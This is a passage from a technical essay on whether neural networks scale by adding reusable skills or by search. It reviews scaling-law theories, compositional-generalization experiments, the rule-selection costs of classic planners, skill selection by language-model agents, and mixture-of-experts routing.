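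Two games contradicted the model more directly. In Oware and Checkers, the agents improved with size up to a point and then got worse. Players in both games remove pieces until one side has none left, so the same few nearly empty boards recur often. The largest Oware networks evaluated these late positions better than smaller networks but were worse at openings, which matter far more for winning. They had learned the openings early in training and then partly forgotten them. In the quantization model, a larger network keeps everything a smaller one knows and adds to it. Neumann and Gros suspect that self-play causes the forgetting, because the correct values of early positions keep shifting as the agent improves. Language models that learn from a fixed body of text don't have this problem, but reinforcement learning is now a large part of their training too.

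### Scaling laws without new skills

A loss curve can follow a power law even if the network never adds a skill. Sharma and Kaplan proposed that networks approximate one smooth function over data that lies on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Such a network could cover the surface with small flat patches. If the surface has d dimensions, halving the width of the patches requires 2^d times as many and makes the error of each about four times smaller. The squared error becomes about 16 times smaller, so the loss falls as parameters^(−4/d). Pythia's exponent of 0.083 would correspond to a surface with about 48 dimensions. On this account, a larger network computes the same function in finer detail everywhere, without adding entries to its library.

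In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) combined this explanation with the quantization model using percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join points into clusters. With few links, the points form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Above a critical density of links, one cluster contains most of the points. If data points are linked when they require related predictions, the separate clusters correspond to quanta and the dominant cluster to a single manifold. Each regime produces its own scaling law. Whether scaling adds skills or refines one function would then depend on how closely connected the tasks are. Brill tested the theory on simulated data, so the results don't show which regime describes natural language.

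Another possibility is that networks learn nearly all the relevant features early but have too few dimensions to store them separately. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a toy model with two regimes. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and the loss depends on the total frequency of those it leaves out. As in the quantization model, the loss then follows a power law if the feature frequencies do. With strong superposition, the loss is close to a power law whatever the frequencies are.

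In a space with m dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling a network's width halves the interference. If developers increase depth and width together, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width. A loss proportional to 1/m then has an exponent of about 1/3 for parameters, close to the Chinchilla figure. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 skills that had to share a smaller number of dimensions and found a similar exponent, 0.34, when the Zipf exponent was 1. The quantization model predicts an exponent of zero in that case.

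A matching exponent is weak evidence for any one mechanism, because several mechanisms can produce the same exponent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the supporting measurements in language models treat tokens as features and come from the output layer. They don't show what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the amount of interference predicts the change in loss.

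### How fast the library grows

If the quantization model is right, a library grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a network ten times as large has ten times as many skills. With Pythia's exponent, that cuts the excess loss by only 17%, because the new skills are all rarer than the old ones. One would expect this pattern without reuse. Each skill takes up the same amount of space however many the network already has, and serves only its own share of the predictions.

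Polygenic samples suggest that real networks do better than this, since a skill that contributes to many kinds of prediction is a shared one. Reuse could also make new skills cheaper to store. Minniti and colleagues extended the derivation to cover quanta of different sizes. If the quantum of rank k needs a number of weights proportional to k^δ, then

number of quanta ∝ parameters^(1/(1+δ))

excess loss ∝ parameters^(−α/(1+δ))

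They ran their experiments with δ = 0, where every quantum needs the same number of weights. A negative δ would describe a library in which later quanta need fewer new weights because they build on earlier ones. At δ = −0.5, a network with ten times the parameters would have a hundred times as many quanta.

The loss curve alone can't distinguish these cases. Pythia's exponent of 0.083 could come from quanta that each need the same number of parameters, with α = 0.083, or from quanta that need steadily fewer parameters, with α at about 0.042. The library would grow much faster in the second case, but the tail of rare skills would also be longer, and the two effects would cancel out in the loss.

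Knowing that the number of skills grows in proportion to parameters doesn't settle the choice between skills and search either. In the earlier example with 100 shared skills, tasks got most of their bits from skills. Suppose developers make that network 100 times larger and increase its training to match, giving it 10,000 skills and a budget of a million bits. If a searcher of x bits still takes x² bits of training, the whole budget now goes to search. If it takes 2^x, search rises only from about 6 bits to 12, and each task still gets about 299 bits from its skills.

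## Do learned skills recombine to cover new tasks?

A network with 10,000 skills could in principle handle a trillion tasks of three skills each, but only if it can combine skills in ways that never came up in training. Researchers call this ability *compositional generalization*. To test it, they choose a set of skills, train a network on some of the combinations, and measure its accuracy on the rest. For example, a network might learn to reverse a string and then sort it, and to sort a string and then delete its vowels. The test would be to reverse a string and then delete its vowels. Researchers often repeat the test with more skills per task, because a single mistake usually makes the whole answer wrong.

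A high score isn't enough to make the case for reuse, because a network that has to practise 80% of all combinations before it gets the other 20% right saves very little training. The case depends on how the training data must grow with the library. A library can keep pace with an enormous range of tasks if the data only has to grow with the number of skills, M. But if the data has to grow with the number of combinations, M^d for tasks of d skills each, the toy model's division by N is roughly right after all. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that a model can't learn each combination from scratch, so it has to learn the basic skills and then pick up a new combination from a few examples.

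### Early theory and Skill-Mix

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argued that lowering a model's loss should be enough to make it better at combining skills. They assumed that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, so a model that predicts almost all text well must be able to handle most of the combinations that appear in it.

In a simplified example, if each skill fails independently 2% of the time, a task that needs five skills succeeds about 90% of the time. If the failure rate falls to 1%, a task that needs ten skills also succeeds about 90% of the time. Halving the error therefore doubles the number of skills a model can combine with the same reliability. With a scaling exponent of around 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as many parameters, without training on any specific combination. But the argument assumes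 that errors are spread evenly. A model that fails mainly when it combines two skills for the first time could have a low average loss and still be bad at new combinations.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested the idea later that year with *Skill-Mix*. They listed about 100 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and 100 topics. For each task, a model has to write a few sentences on a randomly chosen topic, using several randomly chosen skills. Five skills and a topic can be combined in about 7.5 billion ways, so most of these requests can't have appeared in the training text. GPT-4 could do some of the tasks with five skills, while most other models of the time struggled beyond two or three.

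These models are long out of date, and another language model graded their output. Skill-Mix also couldn't show how much data the models had needed for this, because nobody outside the companies knew what was in the training text. Measuring that requires experiments in which the researchers control the training data.

### How much data new combinations need

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built tasks from modules, each a set of network weights. They added several modules together at different strengths to produce a small network, and the task was to reproduce its outputs. Even ignoring the strengths, there are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16. The researchers gave a second network a list of the modules each task used, trained it on some of the tasks and tested it on the others.

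The number of training tasks the network needed rose much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better on withheld tasks, although their extra capacity could have gone into memorizing the training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, plus a term that depends on the precision required. The number of neurons needed to memorize every task would grow with the number of combinations. The proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the smaller solution, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

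Networks also generalized badly if the training tasks left out some modules, or if the modules fell into two groups that never mixed. Generalization did not suffer when a few modules were very common, but it dropped noticeably when some were rare. A rare skill may therefore be hard to recombine even if it appeared in training.

Variety also matters in experiments with images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data and the range of combinations separately, and found that more data helped only if it was more diverse. Varied combinations can lead a network to represent a red square as the sum of a "red" part and a "square" part. Its representation of a red square then equals that of a red circle, minus that of a blue circle, plus that of a blue square. With this structure, seeing two combinations for each colour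 and shape can be enough for the network to handle the rest. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is about 200 pairs out of 10,000, so the data needed grows with the number of concepts.

Adding parts together is a particularly easy way to combine them, but many tasks need one skill's output as the next skill's input. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this case with two lookup tables in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (first released as *The Coverage Principle*). The first table turns a pair of symbols into an intermediate symbol, and the second combines that symbol with a third input to give the answer. They trained transformers on only the inputs and the final answers.

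Both tables were random, so the network's only evidence was which inputs led to the same answer. If two pairs of symbols always lead to the same answer when the third input is the same, they probably share an intermediate symbol. The network can then treat the pairs as interchangeable and use what it has learned about one to answer questions about the other. The *coverage* of a training set is every input that a learner can reach by such substitutions. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance however long training went on. Networks learned the inputs within it faster when more examples supported the substitution.

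Chang and colleagues proved how much data this kind of learning takes. With n symbols, and a learner that needs c shared examples before it treats two pairs as interchangeable, the requirement is, up to logarithmic factors,

training examples ∝ n^(2.5 − 0.5/c)

The exponent is therefore between 2 and 2.5. The measured values were 2.26 for two steps and 2.58 for three. The library is naturally measured here by the number of table entries the network has to learn, which grows as n². Ten times as many entries would take about 13 times as much data for two steps and about 20 times as much for three, while the number of possible inputs would rise by factors of about 32 and 100. The data has to grow faster than the library but much more slowly than the number of combinations.

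Increasing the model's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change the exponents. But writing down the intermediate symbols reduced the exponent for three steps from 2.58 to 1.76 and made the exponents for two, three and five steps nearly identical. Over the range tested, the data needed then grew no faster than the number of table entries.

Reuse became much harder when the second symbol also fed directly into the second table. Two pairs with the same intermediate symbol were then interchangeable only if they also shared the second symbol. The networks formed a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of the second symbol, in effect storing several copies of the same skill. Adding parameters did not fix this, and written steps fixed it only partly.

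Random tables are close to a worst case for reuse because they lack the regularities of ordinary tasks, where the same operation often appears at several steps or the order of two inputs doesn't matter. Chang and colleagues deliberately removed these regularities from their experiments, but they expect networks to be able to exploit them.

### When one skill makes another easier to learn

Recombination can also speed up learning. In the plain version of multitask sparse parity, the subtasks are independent, so the network learns the most frequent ones first. *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a compositional version, in which some subtasks combine others. For example, if two subtasks depend on three positions each, with no overlap, the composite subtask depends on all six.

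There are about 7,000 times as many ways to choose six positions out of 100 as to choose three. This ratio gives an idea of how much harder the composite is to learn directly, although a network doesn't try the sets one by one. Once a network has learned both parts, it only has to combine their answers. Michaud and colleagues found that networks learned the composite tasks much faster when trained on a broad mixture that included the simpler subtasks. Sometimes a network needed the broad mixture to learn a narrow skill at all.

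Frequency alone therefore can't predict the order in which a network learns. Minniti and colleagues replace it with a ratio:

time to learn a skill ∝ difficulty given the skills already learned ÷ frequency

They illustrate the numerator with the function x⁸, which may be hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times in a row. A rare skill can be learned before a common one if the network already has most of the rare skill's parts. Liu and colleagues found that such dependencies can also produce their domino effect.

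The mix of training tasks can determine whether a network uses the parts. In another parity experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained networks on "parent" tasks and on "child" tasks that could reuse a parent's answer. The networks learned the parent tasks first when the child tasks came up 1.1 times as often, but when the child tasks came up five times as often, the networks learned most of them first, apparently by direct shortcuts. The tasks were the same in both cases, so a network won't necessarily build a library of parts just because its tasks share them.

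These parity networks were trained on the composite tasks. The results show that learning the parts first can make each combination easier to learn, but not that a network can perform a combination without training examples of it.

### Teaching a language model to combine functions

The most direct test of whether a model needs those examples comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, 25 functions that alter a string, for example by removing repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16" so the model couldn't guess what each one did.

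The model first learned each function separately. The researchers then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model further on one group, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, with fine-tuning on correct worked solutions.

| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
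|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. Before this training, the model usually ignored part of the combination or misread its structure. Afterwards, most of its mistakes on three-function problems came from misapplying a single function.

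The tested functions had never appeared in a combination during training, so the model only needed to learn each function once and learn how to combine functions in general. With 25 functions there are 15,625 possible sequences of three, so this is strong evidence that the training data needed can grow with the number of skills rather than the number of combinations.

The accuracy was still low. If steps succeed independently and at the same rate, 64% on pairs implies 80% per step, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four. Part of the shortfall may come from functions that lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder. In similar experiments with four functions, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports about 61% accuracy when every function kept the string the same length, but about 50% when some did not.

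Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability to combine skills carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on string combinations raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% for a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skills. A model without those skills failed completely. Combining skills may itself be a skill that a model can learn on one kind of task and use on another.

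### What the 2026 experiments add

Later work also finds that practising single skills isn't enough. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 similar functions and started with a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to three-step problems. It scored 4.8% on new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-step combinations raised it to 42.6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with problems about data structures.

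Kong and colleagues are less optimistic about new functions. They removed eight of the 24 from reinforcement learning, which lowered accuracy on problems that used them. Training on those functions on their own did not restore performance on longer problems, but training on combinations that contained them did. Each new skill may therefore need examples that combine it with other skills, as well as examples of its own. Every addition to the library would then require more training examples, but the total could still grow in proportion to the number of skills if a few combinations per skill are enough. Neither group systematically varied the number of functions, so neither measured that growth directly.

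Findings also differ on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems if its earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without two-part chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first practised combinations under supervision reached about 40%, and then about 50% with half as much training data as the direct approach.

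Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that a model already produces sometimes, so a model that almost never gets a combination right receives almost no reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some pairs before it trained on them, which may explain why it needed no worked examples of combinations.

Results on more realistic tasks are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but did not reliably improve on problems that required two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on combined problems, in which the answer to one problem is part of the next. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

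In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model was trained with reinforcement learning to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. It then solved 60–70% of problems with unseen combinations of features, such as a box that both moves and rotates, up from almost none before training. The paper attributes the contrast with *OMEGA* to the kind of combination required. A programmer can often merge two parts of a simulation without changing either, while a mathematical problem may need a new step that belongs to neither skill. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively new motion, so recombination did not supply skills missing from the library.

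Combinations of the same size can also differ in difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. The models generalized to more numbers and to unseen structures, but they learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and continued to have trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as a + (b × (c − d)). Counting M^d combinations therefore overstates how many tasks a library can handle reliably.

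### Are the combinations really new?

A combination of skills withheld from training may be equivalent to a task the network has already learned. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most common letter gives the same result as finding that letter first and then sorting the one-letter string. A network that has learned one order can get the other right without combining the two skills. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that many earlier successes came from such equivalent tasks.

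Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of six functions, each of which used a random table to replace every letter with another. Different sequences almost never had the same overall effect. After training on 80% of the sequences, networks that had to give the final answer directly scored 0% on the rest, even when each sequence contained only two functions. When the researchers added a function that did nothing, many sequences became equivalent, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With ordinary string functions, such as sorting and deleting consonants, accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did.

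A larger model behaved similarly. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy improved substantially if the training set included other programs that did the same thing, but only slightly if it didn't. They couldn't control how real programs differed, so they acknowledge that something other than equivalence may have contributed.

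Sceptics think a network that answers directly has to learn each overall function separately. The training data needed would then grow with the number of combinations, and a library of parts would help little.

In the same experiments, networks that wrote out the string after every function were almost perfect on withheld sequences of the length they had trained on, including those with no equivalents. Writing down intermediate results turns one unfamiliar task into several familiar ones, which is also how Chang and colleagues' networks came to need less data. Reasoning models now routinely work this way. The 0% score therefore shows a serious limit on what a network can do before it writes anything, but that limit doesn't apply to a model that can use its skills one at a time.

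Equivalence to a single known function doesn't explain all the other successes either. Redhardt and colleagues' networks answered directly, but every selection of modules in their tasks defined a different function. The modules add together instead of acting in sequence, which may be why one pass through the network was enough. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model that practised only single functions scored near zero on three functions in the same tests, so equivalence can't account for the improvement.

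Models that write out each step still need varied training. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step networks did worse when functions appeared in positions where they had rarely appeared in training, and when sequences were much longer or shorter than those in training. Unfamiliar pairs of adjacent functions also caused errors with the ordinary string functions, though seldom with the random tables. For three-step tasks built from 100 skills, showing a model every skill in every position would take 300 cases, and showing it every ordered pair of adjacent skills would take 10,000. Both are far fewer than the million possible sequences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the library's size.

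The string tests also specified which functions to apply and in what order. In Countdown, the player has to choose the operations and their order as well as carry them out. After training on string combinations, Yuan and colleagues' model solved only about 6% of the four-number puzzles.

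## Choosing among skills: where search may return

The string tests specified which functions to apply, but most requests leave that open. Someone who asks why a web page loads slowly hasn't said whether to read the server logs, profile the code or check the network. A model with all three skills still has to choose one, so people who expect search can raise this objection even if they accept that tasks share skills. The *selection cost* of a task is the information or computation needed to decide which skills to use and in what order. The formula for shared skills set this cost to zero.

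### Twenty bits per task

Take again the library of 100 skills whose sequences of three cover a million tasks. Picking one skill out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so picking three in order takes about 20. In general, with M skills and d skills per task,

selection bits = d × log₂ M

The number of bits needed to choose a sequence of skills rises slowly as the library grows. Going from 100 skills to 10,000 raises the number of possible three-skill tasks from a million to a trillion, while the bits needed only double, from about 20 to 40. But the model has to get these bits again for every new task.

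Choosing skills takes the least computation when the task description specifies them. "Shorten this report, translate it into French and turn it into a table" lists three skills in order, so the model only needs rules that link each phrase to a skill. Korf's Cube solver also gets its choices directly from the problem.

If the description doesn't help, storing the right sequence for every task would take far more than the training budget of 10,000 bits, as calculated earlier. The model could instead try sequences at run time. This would take little training, but without feedback along the way the model would need about a million tries per task. If it can check after each step whether it picked the right skill, it needs at most 100 tries per step, or 300 in all.

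Most real tasks give some indication of the skills they need without naming them. Suppose every task has three visible features, such as its subject, format and purpose, and each feature has 100 possible values. That again makes a million tasks. The number of rules the model needs depends on how many features it must combine to identify each skill.

| Features that determine each skill | Rules | Tuning (bits) |
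|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 2,000 |
| Two | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| All three | 3 million | 20 million |

If one feature is enough to choose each skill, the rules take a fifth of the training budget, and the remaining 8,000 bits still give each task 240 bits from its skills. If it takes two features, the rules alone would need 20 times the budget. With v values per feature, there are v³ tasks, and the number of rules is 3v, 3v² or 3v³, depending on whether each choice requires one, two or three features. With three, the number of rules grows in proportion to the number of tasks, N, even though the tasks share all their skills. Reusing skills avoids that growth only when each part of the task indicates the skill it needs.

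### The utility problem

In the 1980s, AI researchers built problem solvers that learned explicit if-then rules, and found that selecting among the rules took computation of its own. One of them, PRODIGY, was a planning program that searched for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. After each problem, it worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a general rule, such as one for rejecting a certain kind of action. The rules were meant to reduce later searches, but the program had to keep checking whether they applied.

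Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated that a rule helps only if applying it saves more time in total than the program spends testing whether it applies. Otherwise, learning makes the program slower. This became known as the *utility problem*.

Suppose a rule takes a millisecond to check at every decision and saves a second of search when it applies. It is worth keeping only if it applies to more than one decision in a thousand. If the usefulness of rules follows a Zipf distribution, only the common ones apply that often. The library then has a best size, and every rule beyond that slows the program down.

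Minton's solution was to monitor each rule during problem solving and discard those that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's book on the project, PRODIGY typically kept about 20% of the rules it generated. With these it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains, nearly as fast as with rules that people had written. The method did not work as well on every kind of problem. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, a 1990 analysis, attributes PRODIGY's success to explanations that were not recursive, meaning that they did not keep applying the same piece of reasoning to its own results.

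Soar, a system intended as a basis for general intelligence, had a similar problem. It saved the result of each solved subproblem as a new rule, called a *chunk*. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) compared eight tasks before and after learning. The chunks reduced the number of steps by a factor of 5 to 14, but four of the tasks got no faster. In a magic-square puzzle, five chunks cut the steps by a factor of 6.6 but made each step 25 times slower, so the total time spent matching rules quadrupled.

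Five rules make a small library, but checking even one rule could require a search. For example, a rule might apply if a path of a certain length leads away from the current point on a map, and the program has to try the possible paths to find out. If every point has three onward links, a rule about paths of ten links can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, partial matches. So although chunking had removed the search for actions, the program still had to do some searching to choose a rule.

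Tambe and colleagues proposed a more restricted language for the rules, which guarantees that no chunk is slow to check but makes some tasks harder to describe. The problem was also uncommon, since only the four slow tasks, out of several dozen in Soar's history, had chunks that were slow to check.

### Matching 100,000 rules

A large set of rules can take a long time to match even when each rule takes little. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, studied seven Soar systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules. The systems used Rete, a matching algorithm that saves partial matches from one step to the next and shares the work when several rules have the same conditions. Even so, matching time rose in proportion to the number of rules. All seven systems solved their test problems more slowly after learning, five of them by more than a factor of ten.

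Much of the extra work could not have led to a match. If a rule requires a red block on top of a green one and there are no green blocks, a new red block can't complete the match, but Rete still does some work on it. Doorenbos's improved version, Rete/UL, disconnects that part of the matching network until the missing item appears. With 100,000 rules, it ran about a hundred times faster than Rete.

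Four of the seven systems then became faster through learning. One that plans the assembly of circuit boards solved its test problems in 175 seconds, compared with 756 before learning. The other three still took about 1.2 to 5 times as long as before learning, but their learning was meant to classify examples more accurately.

A program can therefore consult a very large library with little computation, at least when the rules have exact conditions. A fact such as "block B is red" excludes most of the rules, so the situation provides most of the information needed to select one. Doorenbos could not guarantee this efficiency in general. He conjectured that no algorithm with a reasonable amount of memory is efficient in every case, even for rules that only test whether certain symbols are present.

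### Skill libraries of language-model agents

Language-model agents often have to choose skills by their descriptions in ordinary language, which are much less precise. Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, saved programs that had worked and later retrieved those whose descriptions resembled its current task. Many current agents use skill packages with a name, a short description and longer instructions. The agent first reads only the names and descriptions, then opens the instructions that seem relevant.

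Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of 5 to 200 artificial skills and asked them to pick the right one for each request. Accuracy was above 90% for up to 20 skills but only about 20% for 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy ≈ a ÷ (1 + (M/κ)^γ)

Here *a* is the accuracy for small libraries, κ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of *a*, and γ determines how steep the fall is. For these models, κ was 84 to 92 and γ was about 1.6 to 1.7. If the curve continued to 1,000 skills, accuracy would be about 2%.

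Newer models do far better than that. In *SkillsVote* (2026), GPT-5.5's first choice from a pool of 1,000 skills was correct for 92% of requests. With 79,141 skills, it still beat a specially trained selection model by 16 percentage points at finding every skill a request needed. GPT-5.4 mini did well with smaller pools but much worse with 50,000 or more. Li's models also had to answer immediately with a skill's identifier, while GPT-5.5 ran at a high reasoning setting, so Li's curve is a poor guide to what a model can do when it has time to think.

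The similarity of the skills also matters. Both models always chose correctly when Li's lists contained 20 clearly different skills. Accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when half of the 20 closely resembled the others, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum". The list of 200 covered only 40 categories, with five skills in each, so it inevitably included many similar ones. Part of the decline that Li measured must be due to this similarity.

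*Skill++* (2026) followed a library as it grew from 27 to 731 skills. The model picked the right skills for 115 requests when those skills first became available. By the end, 62 of these requests failed, although neither those skills nor the model had changed. Newer skills with similar descriptions had displaced the old ones or taken up the limited places in the selection.

The proposed remedy compares each new skill with its closest predecessors and rewrites its description to say how it differs and what it doesn't cover. This raised the share of requests for which the model found every necessary skill from 36.4% to 76.3%, so better descriptions supplied much of the information the model had lacked when choosing among skills. A model writes each description only once, when the skill is added, so the number of rewrites grows with the number of skills and not with the number of tasks. This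 supports the case for reuse, but no description can help if a request contains too little information to tell two skills apart.

Agents may also fail to consider the library at all. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three open-weight models 82 tasks along with the skills they needed, then added irrelevant skills. With 1,000 added, the share of needed skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and in about half the runs they opened none. When the same models only had to choose skills, without doing the task, they found 73.9% of the needed ones in the same library.

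In a smaller test with ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the text about the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list was not the main problem. The models could usually recognize the right skills but often didn't choose them while working on a task. *Skill-Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in much smaller libraries. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to 30, and in most failed runs the agent used no skill.

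In Liu and colleagues' experiment, task success fell from 51.6% to 38.6%, a smaller drop than in skill use. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the share of needed skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A strong model can often solve a task without an explicit library, perhaps because its weights already contain the skill or because it can work out a solution.

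Selection also takes time and computation. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to choose and call a tool when it had 120 available, and more than 200 seconds with 180. Creating a skill takes computation too, much as in Minton's accounting. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that an agent typically used about 364,000 tokens to create a skill, and that each reuse saved about 139,000 compared with using a skill written by a person. It therefore took about three uses to save as many tokens as the agent had used to create the skill. For a task that comes up only once, it may take fewer tokens to work out a solution and not store it.

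### Choosing from a shortlist

An agent can choose skills in two stages to avoid examining the whole library closely. *The Router Within* (2026) explains that quickly comparing a task with each skill can miss subtle clues. Letting the model read the task and a skill together catches more of them, but requires a separate run for every candidate. The proposed system therefore quickly compares the task with every skill, then examines only a shortlist in detail.

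Liu and colleagues tested two ways of selecting up to five skills from a library that contained 10,000 irrelevant ones. The first picked the five skills whose descriptions were most similar to the task, and found 62.0% of the needed skills. The second used a language model to write several queries, collected candidates for each, and had a model choose among them, and found 72.2%. The second method counts as search, although it chooses skills rather than complete plans.

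A shortlist fails if it leaves out the right candidate. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), shortlists contained 65% of the necessary tools when drawn from 200 and 44% when drawn from 2,000. At first, agents that lacked a tool could request more without limit, and they completed 40% of the tasks. When they instead tried again with the full catalogue and could then make at most two requests, they completed 90%. The test had only ten tasks, but it illustrates how an agent can recover from a poor shortlist by widening its search.

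### Heuristics propose and search decides

A trained network might also combine the two internally, as Hobbhahn and others argue in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post about what search inside current networks would look like. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and must rely on heuristics, many of which came from careful calculation in earlier games. With more time, the grandmaster looks a few moves ahead but ignores most possibilities and skips over familiar sequences. They expect networks to contain a similar mixture of heuristics and search-like steps, without a separate search module that repeats one simple procedure.

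Their main reason is the limited space in a network that processes its input in a fixed number of layers. It would have to store a copy of the search procedure in each layer that used it, and they think heuristics would use that space better. A commenter replied that the copies could be worthwhile if the same search helped with many tasks. The commenter also cited experiments in which transformers seemed to learn from examples in the prompt by a process close to gradient descent, which would be a fairly general optimization procedure. The argument about space, like Vendrov's similar one, is weaker for models that write out their reasoning.

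The million-task example shows why a mixture could work well. Suppose each skill depends on all three features of the task, so storing exact rules would take 20 million bits. Rules that look at one feature can't identify the right skill, but they might narrow each choice from 100 skills to five. Each rule would then need log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits, and 300 rules would need about 1,300 bits.

The shortlists leave 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, possible sequences, and picking one takes 7 bits. If a searcher that supplies x bits needs x² bits of training, this one needs about 50. The model then has to try at most 125 sequences instead of about a million. Around 8,650 bits of the training budget remain for the skills, enough to give each task about 260 bits. In this example, heuristics provide 13 of the 20 selection bits and search provides the other 7.

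Such a model would count as a mesa-optimizer if it compares the remaining sequences by a criterion represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues' definition sets no minimum number of candidates. But Hobbhahn and others point out that a loose reading would include almost any transformer, because its attention layers scan many inputs and weight some more than others. They care more about whether a model can make long-term plans that could cause serious harm. They expect this ability to improve gradually, with no clear point at which a model switches from heuristics to search.

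The heuristics also limit the harm a wrong criterion can do. If they propose only 125 sequences, the search can't choose a harmful one they left out. But an agent may make many such choices during a task. A hundred choices of 7 bits each add up to 700 bits of selection, so a shallow search that applies the same wrong criterion every time could still steer a long task towards the wrong result.

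## Mixture-of-experts models as built-in libraries

Many large language models use only some of their weights for each token. In a *mixture of experts*, each layer contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a learned *router* sends each token to a few of them. Developers adopted this design because it takes less computation than a *dense* model, which uses all its weights on every token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the company's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, on any one token. This looks much like the library in the case for reuse, which holds many parts but needs only a few for each task.

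### One layer, step by step

A transformer layer first lets tokens exchange information. It then passes each token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, through a small network of its own. A mixture of experts replaces this small network with n parallel ones. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure. The router multiplies the vector by a table of learned weights to get one score per expert, keeps the k highest scores, and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

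weight of expert i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ sum of e^(sⱼ) over the k chosen experts

Here sᵢ is the score of expert i. Each chosen expert processes the vector, and the layer adds their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer skips the other two.

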